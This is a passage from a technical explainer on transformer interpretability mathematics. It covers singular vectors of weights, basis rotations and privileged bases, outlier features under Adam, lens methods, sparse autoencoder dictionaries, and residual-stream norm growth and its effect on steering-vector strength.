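The correction that turns a mean difference Δ into the filter Σ⁻¹Δ divides the part of Δ along each principal component by the variance along that component, so directions with little variance can dominate the result. In the 42-degree example, the component (0.71, 0.71) contains 95 percent of the variance within each class. A classifier reaches 60 percent accuracy using only this component and 87 percent using only the other. Keeping only the top component would therefore lose most of the information about the class.

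### Reading the singular vectors of a trained model

Unlike PCA, which describes the activations on some set of texts, an SVD of the weights describes what the model could do on any text, but not how often it does so. To interpret an output direction, researchers take its dot product with every token's unembedding vector and list the highest-scoring tokens. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) uses this technique to examine heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B that favour factual answers.

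The technique was introduced in 2022 and tested on the GPT-2 family. In the later layers of GPT-2 medium, 70 to 80 percent of the top 50 directions were judged readable, while random matrices gave no meaningful lists. One head had a direction with words for fire at one end and words for ice at the other. Removing the fire direction made the word "fire" less likely where a prompt called for it, and removing other directions had less effect. But removing one direction rarely changed the model's overall behaviour. The method also failed on query-key matrices, perhaps because these respond more to syntax or position than to the meanings of words.

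Merullo and colleagues used singular directions to find connections between attention heads. They studied sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had found that inhibition heads stop a later mover head from attending to the repeated name. Elhage and colleagues had proposed measuring the connection between two heads by the norm of the product of their matrices, divided by the product of their individual norms. In GPT-2 small, this score was too noisy to pick out the known connections.

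The score became much clearer when Merullo and colleagues applied it to one singular term of a head at a time. For a term that writes along u, the term's own gain cancels and the score reduces to ‖Wu‖ / ‖W‖, where W is the later head's matrix, so it measures how strongly the later head reads what the term writes. In one inhibition head, a single term scored five standard deviations above the average. The inhibition score is the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the repeated one. Deleting the top term of an inhibition head generally lowered the inhibition score by 7 to 14 percent.

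Scaling the output of one of these terms made the mover head avoid either the first or the second name in the sentence, regardless of which name was in that position. The term therefore represents a position in a list. The researchers used three such terms together to select among more than two items. In a task where the model had to name the item missing from a repeated list, setting the three values according to the position of the correct answer raised accuracy on three-item lists from 64 to 86 percent. This is good evidence that the terms control the selection, but the intervention isn't a practical way to improve the model because it requires knowing the position of the answer.

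Ahmad and colleagues instead chose the directions by training. They gave every singular direction in GPT-2 small a weight between 0 and 1, then adjusted the weights to keep the model's output close to the original while reducing as many weights as possible to zero. In the value-output and feed-forward matrices, they replaced the activations along discarded directions with activations from an altered prompt that had a different answer. On the task with the two names, about 9 percent of the directions gave an accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.79 for the full model. On a task about gendered pronouns, 3 percent gave 0.75, compared with 0.77. On a task where the model completes a year with a later one, 5 percent of the directions reproduced the original answer only a third of the time.

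These learned selections matched the original output better than the same method with the largest singular values. One direction in layer 11, which promotes "her" and "herself", shows why. Its gain is 22.07, more than twice that of any other direction among the paper's listed examples. But its average reading is 0.755 on prompts that call for "he" and 0.774 on prompts that call for "she". It therefore pushes the output towards "her" by almost the same amount in both cases and cannot help distinguish them, so training set its weight to almost zero.

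Franco and colleagues can study query-key matrices because their method doesn't rely on token lists. To explain why a head attends to a token, they split the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components and project each output onto each singular direction. They then remove the projections with the largest estimated effect on the attention weight until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed projections are the signals that caused the attention, and most used just one singular direction. A language model wrote a description of each signal from the texts where it was strongest, and a second step tested whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. By this test, 63 percent of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B. The test is lenient, since a description only has to do reliably better than chance.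 All the signals also came from just 100 two-name prompts.

The 2026 conference paper *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* proposes interpreting the singular directions of feed-forward matrices as an alternative to training sparse autoencoders. This saves a lot of computation, but a matrix that reads from a residual stream of width 768 has at most 768 singular input directions, while a sparse autoencoder's dictionary can contain many times more.

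### Gains, variance and effect

A direction's effect depends on how much the activations vary along it as well as on its gain. A gain of 0.5 produces outputs with a standard deviation of 5 if the activations along that direction have a standard deviation of 10, while a gain of 3 produces outputs with a standard deviation of only 3 if the activations have a standard deviation of 1. Sanyal and colleagues therefore multiply each gain in a query-key matrix by the square root of the product of two variances, those of the tokens' projections onto the query-side and key-side directions. They argue that if all keys have the same projection, the pair of directions adds the same amount to each of a query's scores, and softmax cancels it.

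In Llama-2-7B, cutting low-scoring directions from four layers that the method marked as redundant raised perplexity from 5.47 to 5.58, while doing the same in four other layers raised it to 8.11. However, the score also falls to zero when all queries have the same reading and the keys differ, even though such a term makes every token attend more to the same keys. In GPT-2 small, the top query-key direction of one head that Ahmad and colleagues examined gives the first token of any text a reading 20 to 25 times that of later tokens. If queries vary little along a direction like this, the score could wrongly mark it as unimportant.

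In some networks, the singular directions with the largest gains do matter most. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) studied small networks that learn to generalise long after memorising their training data. In one kind of network, a weight matrix had 128 singular directions. Keeping the 89 or so with the largest gains preserved 99 percent test accuracy, while keeping the same number with the smallest gains gave 28 percent and keeping a random subset gave 31 percent. Keeping only the smallest removes about 39 of the largest, so the drop in accuracy shows that those 39 are necessary, but not that they are sufficient.

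### Comparing a spectrum with a random matrix

A plot of singular values always declines from left to right, even for a matrix of random numbers. For an m by n matrix with m ≥ n and independent entries of mean 0 and standard deviation σ, nearly all the singular values lie between

σ(√m − √n) and σ(√m + √n)

The range becomes exact as the matrix grows, and the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the distribution within it. For a 3,072 by 768 feed-forward matrix with σ = 0.02, the range is 0.55 to 1.66. For a 768 by 768 matrix, it is 0 to 1.11, so small gains in a square matrix aren't evidence of learned structure. The formula doesn't apply directly to an attention head's value-output matrix, which is a product of two matrices, so its entries aren't independent. Multiplying random matrices of the same shapes as W_O and W_V gives a fairer comparison.

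*Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compared weight matrices from BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B with the Marchenko–Pastur law. Some types of matrix followed the law closely, but others clearly departed from it. The departures occurred among the smallest singular values as well as the largest, and in both cases the corresponding singular vectors overlapped considerably with the principal components of the activations. This is another reason to be cautious about discarding the smallest terms, which an Eckart–Young truncation removes first.

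### Directions that the SVD cannot identify

When two gains are equal, the SVD does not determine their directions. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) has gains of 1 and 1, and any perpendicular pair of unit vectors can serve as its input directions. When two gains are nearly equal, small changes to the matrix can rotate the directions a long way. The matrix with rows (1.001, 0) and (0, 1) has the coordinate axes as its input directions, but changing both zeros to 0.01 rotates them by about 44 degrees. If the first gain were 2, the same change would rotate them by about half a degree. Before interpreting a singular vector, it is worth checking that its gain is well separated from the others, because when several gains are close, only the subspace spanned by their vectors is stable. Even a well-separated direction has an arbitrary sign, since reversing both u and v leaves the term unchanged,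 so both ends of a token list need reading.

The SVD also returns orthogonal directions whether or not the model's features are orthogonal. Suppose a matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), so that it reads one feature along each row and sends each to its own output coordinate. Its singular input directions are (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89), which are the sum and difference of the two feature directions, rescaled to length one. The singular values, 1.26 and 0.63, are well separated, so the singular directions are stable, but neither is one of the two feature directions.

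## Which coordinate axes carry meaning

We can describe an activation using singular vectors as axes or using the coordinates in which the model stores it. Before interpreting a single coordinate, it helps to know whether the model could have used different axes and still computed the same output.

### Changing the basis

A basis of a d-dimensional space is a set of d independent vectors. Every vector in the space is a weighted sum of the basis vectors in exactly one way, and the weights are its coordinates. Take x = (2, 1) and the new axes (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which are perpendicular and have length one. The new coordinates of x are its dot products with the axes, 2 and −1. Likewise, y = (3, 4) becomes (5, 0). Both vectors keep their lengths, √5 and 5, and their dot product is still 10. We call any change to perpendicular axes of length one a rotation, even if it includes a mirror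 reflection. If the new axes are the rows of a matrix Q, the new coordinates are Qx, and multiplying them by Qᵀ restores the old ones.

The axes (1, 0) and (1, 1) also form a basis, but they aren't perpendicular. Since x = 1(1, 0) + 1(1, 1) and y = −1(1, 0) + 4(1, 1), the new coordinates are (1, 1) and (−1, 4). Their dot product is 3, and the cosine similarity falls from 0.89 to 0.51. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) lists which common measurements each kind of change preserves. Any invertible change preserves rank and the overlap of subspaces. Only rotations and uniform rescaling preserve cosines, and only rotations preserve norms.

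### Parts of a transformer that can be rotated

Suppose we replace the residual stream h with Qh everywhere. Every matrix that writes to the stream must then produce rotated outputs, and every matrix that reads from it must undo the rotation:

W_out → QW_out, W_in → W_inQᵀ

A block now reads W_inQᵀQh = W_inh, as before. The embedding and unembedding matrices change in the same way. RMSNorm divides by a length that the rotation preserves, so RMSNorm(Qh) = Q RMSNorm(h). A general invertible matrix would change the lengths of different vectors by different factors, so the outputs would no longer match the original ones.

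The learned gain scales each coordinate separately, so we have to fold it into the next matrix before rotating. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which a rotation can change. Subtracting the mean from (1, 1) leaves zero, but if we first rotate the vector to (1.41, 0), it leaves (0.71, −0.71). *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) therefore allows only rotations that leave the all-ones vector in place, which are the rotations of the remaining d − 1 dimensions. Alternatively, since the subtraction is linear, we can build it into the matrices that write to the stream, and then any rotation works.

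Feed-forward neurons don't have this freedom. ReLU, a common non-linear function, sets negative coordinates to zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1), so the rotation changes the result. The architecture therefore gives the neurons a privileged basis, a set of axes along which single coordinates may carry meaning. This doesn't guarantee that they do, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

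*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses the rotation to help with quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Quantisation works badly when one coordinate is much larger than the rest, because the few available levels must cover a wide range. QuaRot's rotation matrix has entries of equal size and varying sign. In four dimensions, such a matrix can turn (10, 1, −1, 0) into (5, 4, 6, 5), which has the same length but a smaller largest coordinate. After folding in the gains, the researchers rotated the stream of Llama 2 models. The feed-forward neurons needed another rotation while the model runs, applied after the non-linearity and cancelled in the next matrix. With 4-bit numbers, the 70-billion-parameter model kept 99 percent of its accuracy on standard tasks. The small loss came from rounding, since the rotations leave the output unchanged at full precision.

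### Freedom inside an attention head

As mentioned above, a head's query and key matrices can change in compensating ways without altering any score. For any invertible matrix M,

W_Q → MW_Q, W_K → M⁻ᵀW_K

where M⁻ᵀ is the inverse of Mᵀ. The product that determines the scores becomes W_QᵀMᵀM⁻ᵀW_K = W_QᵀW_K. (Papers that write activations as rows put M on the right.) The product is therefore meaningful, while a single query or key coordinate is not. For example, the query (1, 2) has scores of 5 and 7 with the keys (3, 1) and (1, 3). Multiplying the first query coordinate by 10 and dividing the first key coordinate by 10 leaves both scores alone, but the cosine between the keys rises from 0.6 to 0.97.

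Yao and colleagues use this freedom to criticise the explanation of KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosine similarity. KeyDiff could discard different keys for two sets of weights that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues propose comparing keys by the average squared difference between the scores they receive from actual queries, which doesn't depend on M. They don't dispute that KeyDiff works well on real models.

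The rotary position embeddings (RoPE) in Llama and similar models restrict M. They rotate each pair of coordinates at its own speed, and M must give the same result whether it acts before or after those rotations. If the speeds are distinct, M can only rotate and rescale each pair separately. For a head with 128 coordinates, that leaves 64 angles and 64 scales to choose, instead of the 16,384 entries of an arbitrary matrix. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which considers only the angles, found too few of them to be useful for suppressing outliers. The scales can still change the cosines between keys, so the function doesn't determine those cosines even with RoPE.

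RoPE does not restrict changes to the value coordinates. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_V with MW_V and W_O with W_OM⁻¹ leaves the head's output unchanged. Heads in different models are therefore harder to compare, because they may do the same thing in different coordinates. To account for this, *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) first finds the rotation that brings one model's head weights closest to the other's. This rotation is UVᵀ, obtained from an SVD by dropping the singular values.

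### The residual stream has special coordinates after all

Large models consistently have some residual stream coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than the others. This is surprising because the architecture allows any rotation of the stream, so we might expect training to produce features in arbitrary directions. A feature of length one would then contribute about 1/√d to each coordinate, and no coordinate would stand out. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) looked for the cause of the large values in a 200-million-parameter model of width 1,280. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value on at least one of about 131,000 test tokens.

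To avoid relying on a threshold, they measured kurtosis, which is high when a few values are much larger than the rest. For the coordinates x₁, …, x_d of one activation, with mean μ, it is

kurtosis = average of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / (average of (xᵢ − μ)²)²

Suppose 98 coordinates are split evenly between 1 and −1, and two more are 10 and −10. The average fourth power is 201 and the average square is 2.98, so the kurtosis is about 22.6. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. The expected kurtosis is also 3 when features have random directions, because the coordinates of a random direction are approximately normal, and so are sums of them. A value well above 3 is evidence of a privileged basis. A value of 3 doesn't rule one out, because features aligned with the axes could have normally distributed strengths.

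The trained model's kurtosis was far above 3, while a random rotation of the same activations brought it almost exactly to 3. Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes. The outliers remained when they replaced LayerNorm with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for all coordinates. Rounding error was another possible cause, since it could favour keeping large and small features in separate coordinates, but rotating a trained model's weights changed its loss by less than the usual variation between training runs.

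They also trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. One used the same rotation at every read and write, and the other used a different rotation each time. Both performed about as well as the original and had a stream kurtosis of almost exactly 3. With the shared rotation, the outliers reappeared in the coordinates that the blocks used internally, but with independent rotations they were small even there. The outliers therefore seem to depend on many layers storing their weights in the same coordinates.

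This led Elhage and colleagues to suspect Adam, the standard training algorithm, though they did not train with another algorithm. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of that weight's typical gradient size, which makes its step depend on the choice of axes. For a gradient of (3, 4), Adam's first step lies along (1, 1), apart from the sign. In the rotated axes from the first example, the gradient is (5, 0) and the step lies along (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the old coordinates. Plain gradient descent moves along (3, 4) in either set of axes.

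Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, ran that comparison on a 12-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent plus momentum, though gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The model was very small, but Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found the same pattern in GPT-2 models, with kurtosis of 140 under Adam and about 3 under gradient descent. They also ran Adam in randomly rotated coordinates and rotated each update back. Combined with a change to softmax, this cut kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without hurting performance. The softmax change alone did not remove the outliers. The rotation experiment is stronger evidence than a switch to gradient descent, because it keeps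 Adam's adaptive steps and changes only the axes along which Adam takes them.

Adam's preference for the original axes may still help training. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) reports that Adam trains transformers less well when the parameter space is randomly rotated, although some structured rotations do no harm. Rotating only the residual stream is a structured rotation, which may explain why Elhage and colleagues saw no harm from it.

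More recent work generally accepts that Adam plays a large part. *S2D* (2026) treats outlier magnitudes as a preventable result of how Adam updates weights. Other factors also matter, and *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reduced outliers by shrinking what each block adds to the stream. Results with Muon, a newer algorithm that gives all the singular values of an update roughly the same size, are harder to interpret. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with Muon that tolerated 4-bit storage much better than one trained with Adam, but the two models also had different architectures. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found only small differences in activation kurtosis between Muon and Adam. Muon's was lower on four benchmarks, Adam's was lower on two, and they were about equal on the other two.

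High kurtosis also doesn't show that a coordinate has a meaning a person could name. Kaul and colleagues found outliers in the same coordinates whatever the input, and considered them by-products of training. Guda, in *content based privilege transformer residual streams*, argues that a privileged direction should also affect the model's behaviour, and proposes organising the stream around the unembedding vector of the predicted token. Scrambling the highest-variance directions perpendicular to that vector changed the first generated token in 64 percent of prompts. Scrambling a random subspace usually left the output unchanged for many tokens, but part of the difference may be because scrambling high-variance directions can change the stream more.

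### The Fourier basis in modular addition

The right basis made one small network's entire computation readable. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. Each row of its embedding matrix lists the values of one stream coordinate for the numbers 0 to 112. A Fourier transform rewrites such a list as a constant plus cosine and sine waves of 56 frequencies. These components are mutually orthogonal, so with suitable scaling the transform rotates the 113-dimensional space of lists without changing the stream's own axes.

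In the Fourier basis, only six frequencies had a substantial size in the embedding, and later parts of the network used five of them. The network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. Their sum, 420 degrees, is the same angle as 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock. To add angles, the network combines products of cosines and sines:

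cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Here w is 2π/113 times a whole number. The logit for a candidate answer c is a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer, but at any single frequency the highest-scoring wrong answers still get 0.998. Those wrong answers differ between frequencies, so the sum separates the correct answer more clearly.

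The matrix from neurons to logits had an effective rank of 10, with one cosine and one sine direction for each of the five frequencies. Subtracting those ten directions left less than 0.55 percent of the matrix's norm. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Most neurons also depended on just one frequency, so in this network the neuron axes did carry meaning. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studied a simpler network and traced each neuron's eventual frequency to its random starting weights.

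Researchers could try the Fourier basis because modular addition has a known periodic structure. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the approach to other mathematical operations and points out that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition. Nobody knows the right basis in advance for most of what a language model does.

### Coordinates that change between layers

The logit lens treats an intermediate stream as if the remaining blocks added nothing:

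LogitLens(h) = W_U Norm(h)

The logit lens assumes that intermediate layers already represent a prediction along the directions that the unembedding reads, but the architecture doesn't enforce this. An early block could write a feature along (0, 1), and a later one could read it and write the prediction along (1, 0). If the unembedding reads along (1, 0), the logit lens shows nothing until the later block has run, even though the information was already present.

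The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but fails on several other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) shows a sample text on which the logit lens gives no sensible predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token. The lens also systematically favours some tokens. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits, while the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits.

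Their alternative, the tuned lens, learns a matrix A and a shift b for each layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

The shift approximates what later blocks add on average, and the matrix converts the layer's coordinates to those the unembedding uses. The training target is the model's own final predictions, not the true next token. Belrose and colleagues found that this made the predictions more accurate and much less biased. A lens trained on one layer usually worked on nearby layers too, and it transferred better when the two layers' activations had similar covariance matrices. The correlation between this similarity and the loss from transferring was −0.78. These results are consistent with the coordinates changing gradually with depth.

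However, A can be any matrix, so it may do more than change the basis. If an early feature tends to accompany a certain final prediction, A can map one to the other before the model's own layers have done so. Belrose and colleagues found that directions important to the tuned lens also tended to affect the model's output. This shows that the lens uses relevant information, but not that the model has already computed the prediction.

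### Why a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is not a basis

Researchers use sparse autoencoders partly because the residual stream has no obvious basis. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) starts from the observation that there is little reason to expect features to line up with the stream's coordinates. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used sparse autoencoders to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

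The resulting dictionary usually has far more directions than the activation has dimensions, so it can't be a basis, and the same activation has many descriptions. With the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), the vector (1, 1) is either the sum of the first two or 1.41 times the third. The projection formula can't be used to pick one, because VᵀV has no inverse when V has more columns than rows. A sparse autoencoder is trained with a penalty on using many directions, and here the penalty is lower for the third direction alone. If the model combined two separate features, that description would be wrong even though it reconstructs the vector perfectly.

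Rotating the activations doesn't affect this choice, because the dictionary can rotate with them and give the same coefficients and error. But Yao and colleagues point out that a general invertible change alters the reconstruction error, because that error is a squared distance. Training on stretched activations may therefore produce a different dictionary, even if the model's later layers undo the stretch exactly.

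## How vector length grows from layer to layer

In most transformers, the residual stream gets longer as it passes through the layers. In GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer version of GPT-2, its norm grows by about 4.5 percent per layer between layers 5 and 41, excluding the first token, which behaves differently. Over those 36 layers, the norm increases by a factor of about 4.9 (1.045³⁶). Each block reads a normalised copy of the stream, so a block output, steering vector or reconstruction error of a given size matters less when the stream is longer.

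### Square-root and exponential growth

When a block adds a vector u to the stream h, the new squared length is

‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² + 2(h · u) + ‖u‖²

If the layers wrote independent vectors in random directions, the middle term would average zero and the squared lengths would add up. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) uses this argument to show that L independent contributions of length one give a typical norm of √L. Between layers 5 and 41, the norm would grow by a factor of √(41/5) ≈ 2.9, and its growth would slow from about 10 percent per layer to about 1 percent.

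For the stream to grow by a steady 4.5 percent per layer, block outputs must get longer along with it. The length they need depends on their direction. An output perpendicular to the stream must be 30 percent as long as the stream, while one pointing exactly along it needs to be only 4.5 percent as long. In GPT-2 XL, the outputs must point partly along the stream, because at their measured lengths they would cause too little growth if they were perpendicular to it and far too much if they were parallel.

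The amount of growth varies widely between models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base across the layers it analysed. In some models from EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, the norm falls instead, though it grows in others. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) found growth by a factor of 3.1 in EleutherAI's GPT-J, 3.7 in its Pythia and 8.8 in Llama, over the five layers it studied in each model.

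### Where the growth comes from

Because each block normalises its input, a longer stream doesn't by itself make the block's output longer. The two researchers who studied GPT-2 XL in 2023 considered two explanations for why later blocks have longer outputs. The simpler one is that later layers have larger weights. The other is that the number of features present still carries information about size after normalisation. For example, (1, 0) contains one feature and (0.71, 0.71) contains two, but both have length one. If two neurons each output 1 when their coordinate exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, the outputs are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the second is 41 percent longer. The effect is weaker with the non-linear functions that language models use.

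To tell the explanations apart, the researchers compared how each layer would transform the same random inputs, so that any growth in the outputs would have to come from the weights. For attention, they used the Frobenius norm of each head's value-output matrix W_O W_V, which equals the root-mean-square length of the head's output when the input coordinates are independent with variance 1. These norms grew at about the same rate as the real attention outputs. However, when the researchers passed a random vector through all 25 heads of a layer, the sum of the outputs was about five times longer than the real output. This calculation ignores the attention weights, which may favour the first token, whose value output may be small.

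For the feed-forward blocks, they normalised random vectors and ran them through each layer. From layer 30 to layer 43, the outputs grew at the same rate as in normal use, but the outputs were again much longer than normal, and the random inputs switched on about four times as many neurons as real activations did. None of the individual weight matrices grew at the expected rate either. The share of neurons that the inputs switched on did grow between layers 5 and about 20, even when the inputs were random.

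The tests are good evidence that the weights contribute to the growth, but their inputs were too unlike real ones to rule out a contribution from the features as well. The tests also can't show whether the growth comes from the matrices or the normalisation gains, because the researchers had folded the gains into the matrices. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, usually applies to the matrices but not to the gains. For this reason, *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* suggests that the gains produce most of the larger outputs in late layers.

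### Outgrowing old content instead of cancelling it

Weight decay penalises large weights, so the growth may serve some purpose. The researchers suggest that the stream grows because normalisation makes it hard to delete information from it. RMSNorm maps (3, 4) and (30, 40) to the same vector, so a block writes the same output for both. But clearing the first coordinate requires adding −3 to the first vector and −30 to the second. A block can write new content at a greater length without matching the old content exactly. At 4.5 percent growth per layer, anything that later blocks leave alone loses half its share of the stream's length about every 16 layers.

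The researchers presented this as a guess, and it remains one. A block could partly avoid the problem by predicting the usual length of the stream from the rest of its input, which might be how the norm falls in some EleutherAI models. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) also found signs of cancellation in Llama 3.1 70B. After the first few layers, outputs in the first half of the model mostly had a negative cosine with the stream, so they removed some of what was there. Around the middle, the cosine became positive. A block can also erase one feature while strengthening another, which these averages can hide.

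### Whether deep layers do less

A block that adds a perpendicular vector of length 10 to a stream of length 50 turns the stream by 11 degrees. If the stream has grown to 245, the same vector turns it by only 2.3 degrees. In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why the deep layers of many language models contribute little. They start from the derivative of a pre-norm block's output with respect to its input. This derivative is the identity matrix plus a term that normalisation divides by σ, the standard deviation of the stream's coordinates. As σ grows, that term shrinks, and the block comes closer to passing its input through unchanged.

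For a network of L layers, their bound on the size of the whole derivative is a product with one factor per layer:

(1 + A/σ₁ + B/σ₁²) × (1 + A/σ₂ + B/σ₂²) × …

If the variance σ² grows exponentially with depth, the later factors approach 1 so quickly that the product stays below a fixed limit however many layers the network has. The paper derives that the variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially, so the norm grows at least as fast as the square root of depth and at most exponentially. The derivation assumes that activations and weights are independent and normally distributed, properties that training does not preserve. It also treats A and B as constants, although the weights in GPT-2 XL have a larger effect in later layers.

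Exponential growth puts a lower limit on how much each layer writes. By the triangle inequality, a layer can't lengthen the stream by 4.5 percent unless the sum of its attention and feed-forward outputs is at least 4.5 percent as long as the stream. But normalisation cancels changes in length alone, so how much a layer changes what later blocks read depends on how large the part of its output perpendicular to the stream is, relative to the stream's length.

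Experiments on trained models show weaker deep layers. Sun and colleagues removed one layer at a time from Llama 2, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models and tested the resulting models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Removing a deep layer usually reduced accuracy only slightly. In DeepSeek-7B, the angle between the streams at neighbouring layers fell below 36 degrees after layer 18. By contrast, in BERT-Large, which normalises the stream after each addition, removing early layers did the least harm. The same contrast appeared between two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they normalised, so the placement of normalisation is a likely cause.

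Layers described as "less effective" still contribute to predictions. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the length of a layer's output relative to the residual stream dropped sharply around the middle, then rose again in the last few layers. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers computed or on predictions for future tokens, but it affected the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. These later layers seem to refine the next-token probabilities without producing intermediate results that other layers need. A multiple-choice exam with four options could easily miss such refinements.

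Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, trained models with 12 to 32 layers and replaced each layer in turn with the best linear map. They counted a layer as effective if replacing it raised the loss by more than 10 percent. All 12 layers of the shallowest model were effective, compared with 18 of the 32 in the deepest. The deepest model had a slightly lower perplexity, 13.47 against 13.72, though it had over twice as many parameters.

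*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) gives two reasons why writing longer outputs is a poor way for later layers to make up for a longer stream. Weight decay penalises the larger weights this requires. Normalisation also hides the length of each token's vector, so a layer can match the average length but writes too much for some tokens and too little for others. The paper's alternative removes the part of each output that is parallel to the stream and sets the length of the remainder relative to the stream's length. It outperformed ordinary transformers, with a larger advantage in deeper models, and the ordinary models reached norms up to 120 times larger.

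A simpler remedy from Sun and colleagues multiplies the normalised input to layer l by 1/√l. In a 130-million-parameter model, this kept the variance in the final layer to about 25, versus up to 175 without it. In a billion-parameter model, it lowered perplexity from 17.02 to 15.71. These gains suggest that unchecked growth hurts performance, though the scaling could also help training in other ways. The scaling may not help very deep models. *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes a competing method, found that models with the 1/√l scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-norm models kept improving up to 256. According to *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025), models that start shallow and gain layers during training make more use of their later layers, even when they also use the 1/√l scaling.

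### Choosing the length of a steering vector

A steering vector of length 10 is 20 percent as long as a stream of length 50 but only 4 percent as long as one of length 245. If an experiment adds the same vector at every layer and finds the strongest effect early on, it may only have found where the stream is shortest. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore reports a relative strength alongside the raw coefficient:

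relative strength = ‖added vector‖ / average ‖h‖ at that layer

The average length should leave out the first token, whose vector can be many times longer than the rest. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids averaging by setting the added vector's length to a fixed fraction of the length of each token's vector. The fraction ranges from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and a given fraction produces the same relative length at every layer and in every model.

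Adding a steering vector as long as the stream vector (a fraction of 1) is often far too strong. In the model that *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steered, the stream had an average norm of about 244 to 391 at layers 22 to 24, while the differences between class means had norms of 33 to 59. A vector as long as the stream would have moved the activations about seven times as far as the class means differ. *FearCaut-Qwen* predicted that this would produce degenerate text, so it used the length of the mean difference as its unit. The two conventions are compatible as long as a paper states which one it uses, since one mean difference here is roughly 0.14 of the stream's norm.

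Adding vectors at equal relative strength still doesn't make two layers fully comparable. If a vector is added at layer 5 of GPT-2 XL, its share of the residual stream's length falls to about a fifth of its initial value by layer 41, unless later blocks amplify it. The vector also passes through 36 more layers that can respond to it than a vector added at layer 41 does.

### Comparing distances and reconstruction errors

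Squared errors are even more sensitive to length. Suppose one sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations of norm 50 with an error of length 10, and another reconstructs activations of norm 245 with an error of length 49. Both errors are 20 percent of the activation's length, but the squared errors are 100 and 2,401. Comparisons between models have the same problem. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, residual stream vectors were 4.8 to 20.1 times longer in GPT-J and Pythia than in Llama at matching layers, a factor of 23 to 404 in squared distance.

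Dividing the squared error by the squared norm removes the difference in scale but can make a reconstruction look too good if the activations share a large constant part. If the average squared norm is 2,500 and the mean activation accounts for 1,600 of it, a squared error of 100 is 4 percent of the total but 11 percent of the 900 that varies between inputs. The second percentage is usually more informative.

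Length also affects the training of a sparse autoencoder that penalises the sum of its coefficients. Making the activations 4.9 times longer multiplies the squared error by 24 but the penalty by only 4.9. So with the same penalty setting, the autoencoder for the later layer will tend to use more directions per activation. Rescaling each layer's activations to a common average length before training avoids this.

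### Freezing or recomputing the normalisation

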